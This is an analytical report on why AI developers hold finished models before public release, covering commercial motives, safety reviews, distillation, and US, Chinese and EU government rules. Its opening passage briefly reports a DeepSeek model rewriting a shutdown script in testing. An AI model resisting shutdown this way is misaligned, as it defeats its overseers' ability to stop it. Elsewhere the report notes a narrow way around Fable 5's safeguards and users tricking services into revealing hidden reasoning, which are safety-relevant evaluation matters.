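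If Concordia's results are right, the August V4-Pro would probably be in L1 in every field, since its abilities were below those of the leading open models. DeepSeek could then have published it without the ethics committee's approval, despite the shutdown result, because the tiers mostly compare abilities and rewriting a shutdown script partly reflects a model's tendencies. DeepSeek's ordinary assessment does cover tendencies, but L1 doesn't separately require the committee to consider them.

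The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 reports that it may invite outside experts, but the policy does not give outsiders a veto. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. It also notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models.

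Future model cards must confirm that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy, name the fields evaluated, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. If DeepSeek publishes this information at launch, any repeat of the SemiAnalysis survey should count its new models among the releases with timely safety results. A missing result will then be much stronger evidence that DeepSeek skipped the tests than it was for V3.2.

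## Why companies choose long or short holds

A company that holds a finished model gains time for testing and preparation, but loses sales and attention while competitors improve. Caution best explains why Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and the need for attention probably encourages shorter holds at DeepSeek and xAI. Companies also complain of having too few chips, but that better explains why some of them publish weights than how long they wait to release a model.

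### A finished model loses ground

Nathan Lambert argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model looks best on the day its training ends, because its abilities stay the same while other companies' models improve. He said a developer should therefore run its tests and then release the model quickly "to maximize the perceived quality" of its work. He thought DeepSeek did this very well.

Models have recently gained about one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a two-month hold loses a developer roughly two points against its rivals. That would erase a two-point lead and lose the developer first place, while a developer already four points behind would fall to six behind. By Lambert's argument, then, developers at the frontier should hurry most. But OpenAI held GPT-4 for months, and DeepSeek, which was behind, probably released V3 within weeks.

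The argument fits DeepSeek better if the company is trying to have the best open-weight model, since it can win that contest. Moonshot AI similarly advertised Kimi K3 as the first open model of its size.

A developer can also get credit for a model without releasing it. OpenAI presented o3's test results months before its release, so it could claim the lead while it kept working on the model. Less established companies may find it harder to impress people with results that nobody can check, which would give them more reason to release early.

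### Safety reviews

Lambert said Anthropic releases models more slowly because safety is central to its culture. The company reviews models internally, informs governments about them and lets AISI test them before release, and he said each of these steps adds delay.

On a podcast, Dylan Patel repeated a rumour that Anthropic had a model better than o3 but considered its written-out reasoning too alarming to release. R1's reasoning sometimes switches between Chinese and English, or turns into gibberish, before reaching the right answer. Patel thought models that carry out tasks need a higher standard of safety than chatbots, because they can do something the user never wanted.

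The rumour is weak evidence of a long hold. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length and show its reasoning, in February 2025, within weeks of the podcast. If this was the rumoured model, Anthropic didn't hold it much longer. Patel also cited Amodei's remark about when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but most of the nine or ten months he counted came after the model's public release.

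Mythos Preview is stronger evidence that caution lengthens holds. Anthropic withheld it because of its hacking ability, even though the company's own rules allowed a release, and so held a more dangerous model longer than its ordinary ones. For ordinary models, outside testing is usually too short to explain a hold of several months. Internal reviews could take much longer, but Anthropic's one-day check on Mythos Preview shows that even an unusual review can be quick.

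Caution also varies among Chinese companies. PodRocket describes Alibaba and ByteDance as more conservative about safety and security than developers with fewer resources. If this caution affects release schedules, Alibaba should hold comparable models longer than DeepSeek or Moonshot does, but nobody has published the training dates needed to check. Large companies also have more products and customers to protect, so a longer hold at Alibaba could reflect its size as much as any concern about AI risk.

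### Running the model for customers

A closed developer needs enough chips to run its model for all its customers. If it has too few, it may hold a large model until it gets more chips or makes the model run on fewer. In August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, Sam Altman said of OpenAI, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them," and blamed a lack of capacity, according to Fortune (2025). This is direct evidence that a chip shortage can delay a release, although Altman had a reason to emphasise the shortage, since he said in the same conversation that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

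Publishing a model's weights lets other companies run it on computing capacity they have already built, according to Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). He thinks American export controls, which restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, make this more attractive but don't fully explain why Chinese companies publish weights.

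Other companies quickly added capacity for Kimi K3, as Chan expected. Within four days of the model's hosted launch, demand had exceeded Moonshot's capacity and the company had stopped accepting new subscriptions. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

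But Moonshot opened K3 to the public despite the chip shortage, then limited the number of customers. The company probably knew it might run short, because it had also struggled to meet demand for K2.5 earlier in the year. At the time, some business customers offered prepayment guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars for priority access, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). A closed developer could also limit customer numbers, or charge a high price at first, so a lack of chips doesn't force it to hold a model back completely.

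The shortage doesn't explain when Moonshot released the weights either. If Moonshot had mainly wanted other companies to take load off its servers, it could have published the weights at launch, or as soon as it had to turn subscribers away. It waited until the date it had announced, and until then K3 was available only through Moonshot.

The licence also gives Moonshot some control over who hosts the model. A company that sells access to AI models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have together made more than $20 million in any 12-month period. Moonshot can use these agreements to seek payment from the large hosting companies that add the most capacity.

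Open weights don't always help immediately, as DeepSeek found with R1. On 6 February 2025, 17 days after releasing the model, DeepSeek stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts because it had too few servers, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025). Other companies could already host R1, but Lambert said most of their services barely worked, and Patel estimated they were five to seven times as expensive to run as DeepSeek's. K3's hosts were better prepared, perhaps partly because Moonshot released additional software with the weights.

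Very large models may be impractical for anyone to host. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told the newsletter writer Shao that Chinese developers could train a giant model comparable to GPT-4.5 but would struggle to serve it. Some see no need to publish such a model's weights, because nobody would use them. A lack of chips can also delay a release by slowing training, though that delay comes before the holding period begins. One Chinese developer told Lambert about a pretraining run so long that he considered it a serious risk to the company.

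### Distillation and internal use

Some companies may never release their best models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models that can substantially speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

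The study gives inconsistent figures for how many participants expected companies to keep such models internal. According to its abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for their own use. According to its results section, 20 participants gave a clear answer, of whom half (10) expected internal use and a fifth expected public release. Adding the six with more mixed views to those 10 gives 16, still one short of the abstract's 17. The figure of 10 is safer because the study explains how it reached it.

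Competition was the most common reason researchers gave for expecting internal use, coming up in 12 interviews. In ten interviews, researchers argued that companies would rather use their limited chips for research than for customers, and in six they raised the danger that a release would spread the model's capabilities. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews as a reason companies would release models. These counts show which arguments the researchers find plausible, but forecasts about future models from a small, self-selected group can't establish why companies held earlier ones.

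One participant, a former researcher at a frontier company, suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. Patel's estimate of OpenAI's profits allows a rough comparison with selling the same computing to customers. He put the gross margin on running its models, meaning the share of revenue left after the cost of running them, at more than 75%. At exactly 75%,

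revenue = computing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin) = $100,000 ÷ 0.25 = $400,000

The research would then be worth two and a half times as much as the sales, though the $1 million figure was only an illustration. The company also needs cash for bills such as electricity, which the estimated value of its research doesn't provide. It therefore has a reason to use some of its chips internally while selling enough access to finance the rest.

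Companies also have reason to keep a large model private because competitors might distil it. A PhD student in the study expected companies to use such a model only to train cheaper ones to sell, because the large model would be too expensive to offer and too easy for competitors to learn from. Customers might get the cheaper models soon after training, but the company would never release the large one.

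Fear of distillation explains permanent withholding better than a hold of a few weeks or months. If a company releases a model 60 days after finishing it, competitors can still distil it 60 days later, and the company has given up 60 days of sales. A company that fears distillation might do better to release the model and limit what competitors can extract from it.

Anthropic evidently takes distillation seriously, but the concern did not prevent it from releasing Claude Fable 5 publicly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic passes certain requests related to distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. TechSpot adds that Fable 5 has safeguards to detect users who try to collect its outputs in bulk.

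Lambert doubts that distillation is as large a threat as some American companies suggest. He told Shao that Anthropic's evidence did not show theft on a massive scale. He distinguishes a customer who pays for ordinary access and trains on the answers from one who tricks the service into revealing the model's hidden reasoning, which is more useful for training. Even if Lambert is right, fear of distillation could still affect how long a company holds a model.

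### Leaders and followers

A company with few customers can gain more from attention than from protecting its model. Lambert told Shao that American businesses are the most valuable market for AI but that Chinese developers can't sign many contracts with them. Publishing weights gives these developers another way to reach those businesses. The coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune (2026), and Lambert thinks this kind of endorsement benefits Moonshot even when it isn't paid.

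This approach has won users. In one week of July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026). The ranking leaves out people who buy access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it doesn't show that Chinese models lead the whole market. But it does cover developers who can switch models easily, and they are the easiest audience for a new AI company to reach.

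OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, earn more by keeping their weights private, as Lambert points out. That does not explain why they would hold a finished model, since an unreleased model brings in no revenue. A startup founder in the study by Field and colleagues said that "holding a model back is expensive" because laboratories must keep showing investors that revenue is growing.

A market leader can afford to wait longer than a newcomer if its new model would mainly replace sales of its old one. If customers spend $100 million a month on the leader's current model and would spend $120 million on its successor, each month of delay costs the leader $20 million. A newcomer whose first model would earn $60 million a month loses all $60 million by waiting. The leader's advantage disappears if its customers start leaving for a competitor. This could help explain why OpenAI, which had no close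 rivals at the time, held GPT-4 for so long, although it also spent that time on safety work.

An open developer might also wait because publishing weights helps its rivals. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports that some people in the Chinese industry expected to gain more by waiting for DeepSeek's next model than by running months of their own experiments. They said that Moonshot and Zhipu AI had built recent models on DeepSeek's work, but AI Proem couldn't verify this. Lambert is sceptical because both companies spend heavily on training their own base models. DeepSeek's quick release of V3 suggests that it valued influence more than staying ahead of other Chinese developers. On the podcast, Lambert and Patel also described open releases as a way to recruit researchers.

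### Product work and launch dates

Developers spend part of a hold turning the model into a product. Anthropic, for example, had to build a system for Fable 5 that reroutes risky requests. Companies that publish weights avoid some of this work but have other preparations to make, including legal work. Lambert told Shao that this legal work helps explain why large American companies with other sources of revenue don't release open models. Legal duties to governments can also add delay.

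DeepSeek may have postponed V4 to make it cheaper to run. AI Proem's writer visited Beijing around the Spring Festival in February 2026, when people expected a release, and heard that DeepSeek was still working on a major efficiency improvement it had found. Others blamed the delay on competitors hiring away important staff. Either account could explain the delay, but neither shows that DeepSeek was holding a finished model.

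Companies may also wait for a good launch date. DeepSeek does not seem to have done so with V3. "Who releases the day after Christmas?" Patel asked on the podcast. R1 came out on the day of the American presidential inauguration, but he thought DeepSeek was simply working quickly and wanted to finish before Chinese New Year. Moonshot planned its publicity for K3 more carefully, with a countdown page that offered email alerts for the release of the weights. By 23 July, the company was promoting the model at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

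When a company fixes its launch date in advance, the length of the hold depends partly on when training happens to end. If training ends a week early, the hold is a week longer, even though the company is no more cautious. Differences of a few days between companies are therefore weak evidence that their policies differ.

### Cases that separate the explanations

Meta's move to closed models suggests that business interests matter more than stated principles. In early 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the world would adopt an open-source standard for AI and that this standard should be American. He said DeepSeek's success had strengthened his belief in this approach. By April 2026, Meta had released Muse Spark, a closed model. Lambert thinks companies can easily present open release as a principle while it suits them, and notes that Zuckerberg stopped doing so when Meta's approach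 changed.

Having another way to reach users may matter more than being ahead or behind in a developer's decision to publish weights. Meta doesn't perfectly fit the idea that developers who are behind publish weights to get attention, because it turned to a closed model after Llama 4 disappointed. But Meta already reaches a huge audience through its own apps, while Moonshot has no comparable way to reach American customers.

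Computing capacity does not neatly separate open developers from closed ones either. PodRocket quotes Epoch AI estimates that Meta and OpenAI each had about 11% of computing capacity and Anthropic about 6%. Meta gave Llama away even though it had enough chips to serve many users itself, and Anthropic stayed closed with roughly half of Meta's capacity. Every Chinese developer had far less than these three, so a shortage may still matter in China.

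OpenAI's decision to delay gpt-oss by about three weeks is the clearest evidence that safety testing can lengthen a hold. Altman said the delay was for more safety tests, and the evidence fits that reason better than the alternatives. Other companies could run the model, so OpenAI didn't need to wait for chips. It had stronger closed models to sell, so keeping gpt-oss private protected little revenue. Waiting made gpt-oss slightly less impressive next to its competitors. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss, so its launch plans may have influenced the date. The release fits a pattern Krywko describes, in which OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models but keep their most capable ones closed.

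xAI's quick release of Grok 3 shows that a closed developer near the frontier doesn't need a long hold. xAI was a newcomer with customers to win, and it later received a D in the AI Safety Index, so either a need for attention or a lack of caution could account for its speed. The known dates can't show which mattered more. Several other explanations are just as hard to separate.

| Explanations | Why they are hard to separate | Evidence that would help |
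|---|---|---|
| Safety reviews and a lack of chips | The most capable models tend to be both the most dangerous and the most expensive to run | Holds for small models with dangerous abilities |
| Fading quality and the need for attention | Both give newcomers a reason to hurry | Holds at an established leader before and after a close rival appears |
| Safety and fear of distillation | Giving access only to trusted partners reduces both risks | Internal records of why a company restricted a model |
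| Safety reviews and product work | Staff can do both during the same weeks | The dates when each was finished |

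## How governments lengthen or shorten the wait

Governments can delay a model's public release after its developer is ready. The clearest case is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to release to everyone on 26 June 2026. At the US government's request, OpenAI gave it only to a small group of partners and waited at least 12 days for permission to launch more widely. Written rules seldom add a fixed delay. Most apply when a company releases a model, and it is often unclear whether they cover models used only inside the company.

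| Rule | What it asks for before release | Downloadable weights | Internal deployment | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Early government access, voluntary on paper | Not exempt if the model is good enough at hacking | Not directly | Up to 30 days before partners get the model |
| California's SB 53 | A published report on the model | Covered | Covered | No set wait |
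| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | Security assessment and filing for some public services | An upload abroad probably doesn't trigger them | Not covered | No set wait |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | A licence for listed technologies | Covered, with simplified licensing | Not covered inside China | Unknown |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assessment and reduction of serious risks | Covered | Disputed | 20 business days suggested for most evaluations |

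### Early access for the US government

The American government was already testing some models before release. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June went further. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the strongest models. According to the fact sheet, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance.

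According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", and developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The public may wait longer. A draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

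How much a review lengthens a hold depends on what else the developer is doing at the time. If the review runs alongside the company's own preparations, then

added wait = day the review ends − day the company would otherwise have released

or zero, if the review ends first. Suppose a company plans to hold a model for 50 days and gives the government access from day 10 to day 40. The review adds nothing. A company that planned a 14-day hold and gave access on the first day would have to wait 16 days longer. A fixed review period mostly affects companies that release quickly, and they can reduce the effect by handing over a nearly finished version during training.

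### GPT-5.6

The request to OpenAI came less than four weeks after the order. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. On the day of the limited launch, OpenAI confirmed that it was acting at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

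Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch for that day, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the hold the government caused. That is usually hard, because outsiders don't know when a company would otherwise have released its model. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Both statements appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The government therefore added at least 12 days, plus any time OpenAI needed between clearance and launch. OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview, so it may have got some use out of the delay.

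### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department intervened three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a letter on 12 June ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

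On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but did not mention Fable 5 in its letter, according to Fortune (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*), after 19 days without it. Some news reports rounded this to two weeks and others to three.

Those 19 days don't count toward Fable 5's holding period, which ended with the public launch on 9 June. But the episode gives other developers a reason to hold their models longer. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and the government still ordered the suspension. Other companies may wait for a clear sign of approval to avoid being suspended too, even if no law requires one.

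Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the suspension was justified. Anthropic said officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison with other models is still a serious objection, because suspending one product achieves little if customers can do the same thing with another. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which does not explain what had been wrong with it.

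The order also applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. It therefore restricted internal deployment, which rules about release normally leave alone.

### Whether the framework is really voluntary

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for early access, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check what a company has to do or how long the government takes. If a developer holds its next model for two months, they may not know whether the company or the government caused the delay.

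The Center for American Progress argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. It says no single measure created this system, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic can't freely refuse a government request. Two weeks after the suspension, OpenAI accepted a delay it openly disliked, which fits the argument well. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its wider relationship with the government, or shared some of the government's concerns.

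The government intervened twice in one month, which shows that it can stop or delay a launch, but not that every strong model now needs permission. The think tank accepts that restricting a dangerous model may be legitimate, and it wants Congress to provide for disclosure and court review. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

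### The accord, SB 53 and the bills before Congress

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments whose title uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Officials and the companies agreed the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

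These dates are for setting up oversight, and none sets a minimum wait before a model's release. An auditor could examine a company's controls without delaying any release. If the auditor found a serious fault, the company might postpone a launch, but that would be its own decision, because the accord is "nonbinding", according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

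California's SB 53 legally requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it. Deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers downloadable weights as well as hosted access. The law has no waiting period and requires no approval, so a company can publish the report and the model at the same time.

SB 53 is more unusual in covering models that nobody outside the company can use. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. A model held for six weeks could be finished and released between two summaries, but one held for six months should appear in at least one before release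 if the company assessed it.

Congress is considering giving the government stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Effect on release |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government could block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards |
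| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government could block a model, place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would affect holding periods most directly, since every advanced model would have to wait for a decision before release. If the government only has the power to block a release, a company can keep to its own schedule unless the government acts in time. The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the companies. They could start work before training ended, so they might add little to the holding period. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to begin.

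### China's rules for services and for weights

China's main rule on chatbots, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, applies to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The measures don't set a timeframe for this, and developers seldom disclose how long it took.

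The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so internal deployment is exempt. A developer that only uploads weights to a foreign platform such as Hugging Face also seems to be exempt, because it isn't providing a service to people in China. But if anyone, including the developer, runs the model as a public chatbot in China, the rules apply to that service.

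This could produce different waits for the same model. A Chinese company could publish the weights abroad while its domestic service was still being assessed, and the foreign release would end the holding period. If the company preferred to launch both together, as DeepSeek did with the V4 preview, a slow assessment would delay the weights too.

China has no formal filing for weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government could certainly stop a release, by legal or other means. He concludes that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That seems right, but officials may not have examined each model before it came out, so their inaction is weaker evidence than a decision to approve would be.

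Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 did not make clear whether Beijing supports open weights. Some observers took his call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" as an endorsement. Webster points out that the phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed. Xi then called for efforts to "ensure security and controllability" and ended by asking for better protection against loss of control. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the speech, so the remarks evidently did not amount to an immediate ban.

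Beijing has good reason to leave open releases alone because they spread Chinese technology around the world. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that government support had played a substantial part in the growth of open-weight models, but saw no guarantee that it would continue. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this support, because the authorities already monitor the platforms where people would have to organise. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to do so. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might decide that models with abilities like those of Claude Mythos are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

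The draft export controls that China's commerce ministry issued on 16 October could give officials a more regular way to intervene. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. It would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

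The exemption helps people who share weights that are already public. It may not help a developer about to publish new weights, because the technology in them may not be public yet. If that technology is on the list, the developer may need the simplified licence before publishing. The developer could still offer hosted access abroad immediately, in which case the draft would lengthen the wait for weights but not the holding period.

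So far there is no sign of such an effect. Moonshot's K3 came out before the draft appeared, and its weights followed the hosted launch by 11 days. For K3.1 Pro, which came out after the draft, the gap was 12 days. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and the final list may differ. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that, in the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

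### The European Union's testing period

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce serious risks. Releasing downloadable weights counts as putting a model on the market, just as offering hosted access does. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not from these duties.

Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they should manage risks throughout a model's life and proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. The code also describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most evaluations, as miclchen notes. AEF-1, another standard from 2025, gives the same figure for evaluating substantially new systems.

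Twenty business days is 28 calendar days. If evaluators could start only when training was finished, a developer that planned a two-week hold would need at least two more weeks. But much of the testing can be done on earlier versions, so the code may not lengthen the hold at all. How much testing has to be repeated on the final version depends on how different that version is.

Outside evaluators have usually had far less time. The American government's testing centre, for example, had one week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These short periods suggest that the 20-day figure has not yet become the norm for outside testing. Anthropic may still have followed the code, because its own staff may have tested for longer.

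### Whether EU law covers internal deployment

The AI Act doesn't expressly mention internal deployment, and lawyers can argue either way about whether the Act covers it. The best argument that it does starts with the definition of "putting into service", which covers supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its staff in Dublin a new coding assistant seems to be doing that.

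The Act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them, and its rules for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market, which sounds like selling it. Pistillo argues that the rules can also cover internal use, citing Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff almost always use a model through such a system, so this reading would cover most internal deployment in the EU.

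One of the better objections comes from the same recital, which says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act separately excludes testing before a product reaches the market or enters service, and systems and models built and used only for scientific research and development.

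Pistillo concludes that internal deployment could fall under the Act unless scientific research is its sole purpose. An American company that uses an unreleased model to help design the next one could call this scientific research, but a regulator could reply that the work also serves a commercial product. The regulator would still need to show a connection to the EU. Staff in Europe using the model would probably be enough, and staff there using its output might be. If the model and everyone who uses it or its results stayed in San Francisco, the case for applying the Act would be much weaker. The Act's reach is therefore least certain when AI is used to help build stronger AI, which is the use that worries many researchers most.

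### Whether release rules reward keeping a model internal

A rule that applies only when a model is released raises the cost of release but not of internal use. This gives companies some reason to keep models to themselves, but for most products the reason is weak. Suppose a model would earn $1 million a day for 200 days before a successor replaced it. A 30-day review would cut its earnings from $200 million to $170 million. The review would change the company's decision only if the company valued keeping the model to itself at between $170 million and $200 million.

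The more common effect is probably a longer period of internal use before release. During a 30-day review, the company can't sell the model but can still use it for research, perhaps on chips that would otherwise have served customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which Pistillo cites, found that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in February and March 2026. If every frontier developer had to wait another month and training continued at the same pace, that lead would grow to about three months.

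Early government access makes holding a model for internal use less secret, because officials can study the model while the public waits, but it doesn't limit how the company uses it. SB 53 comes closer to setting a limit, since its duty to manage catastrophic risk also covers internal use. Amodei's proposal would go further by requiring developers to wait before using a new model for capabilities research, which would restrict the internal use that makes a long hold attractive.

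Regulators could also attach duties to training instead of release. The AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, which can happen well before training ends. The same dispute about internal deployment makes it unclear whether the duty applies to a model that never leaves the company. Where it does apply, the developer can't postpone the notice by delaying the release.

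## What one developer's hold achieves when rivals release openly

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that nearly matched it at building cyberattacks. A hold this short can protect people only if defenders use the time to find security flaws, fix them and get the fixes to users.

### The cases for and against holding

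The argument for holding a model is that it gives defenders a head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Critics reply that the gap is too short to matter. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren agreed with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He took the agencies to believe that no one could still limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Earlier that week, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's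 Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI), was already out.

A hold can also delay the wrong people, because a small software project outside the partner programme has to wait while a state agency may be able to steal the model's weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent. Commey points out that controlled access protects the developer's subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it improves security.

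### A model of who has to wait

Commey turned this disagreement into a mathematical model. It starts with a laboratory that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers, and defenders spread across many organisations.

If the laboratory withholds its model, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. After t years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). If q is the model's usefulness to the group, an immediate release would therefore have added

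expected extra capability = q × e^(−λt)

The table applies this after one year, using Commey's illustrative rates and assuming the model is equally useful to everyone.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Chance of having a substitute after a year | Extra capability from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Near 0 | Almost q |

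At these rates, a release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Critics of holding tend to emphasise the first result, and supporters the second.

Commey then compares four policies: permanent controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey scores each policy by adding up its benefits minus its harms over time, with less weight on later years, and then subtracting a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. With the illustrative inputs, early access for defenders scores best at −1.07, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46, and minimally restricted weights score −1.96.

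The ranking depends heavily on the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities. When Commey widened the range of inputs, controlled access ranked first in 32.3% of cases, close to the 33.4% for open weights with safeguards.

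The model is more useful for finding out which facts matter. The case for controlled access depended more on how many casual attackers a release would enable than on how quickly sophisticated adversaries could find substitutes. Controlled access was the better option in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was lowest and 38.2% when it was highest, compared with 25.3% when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they were fastest.

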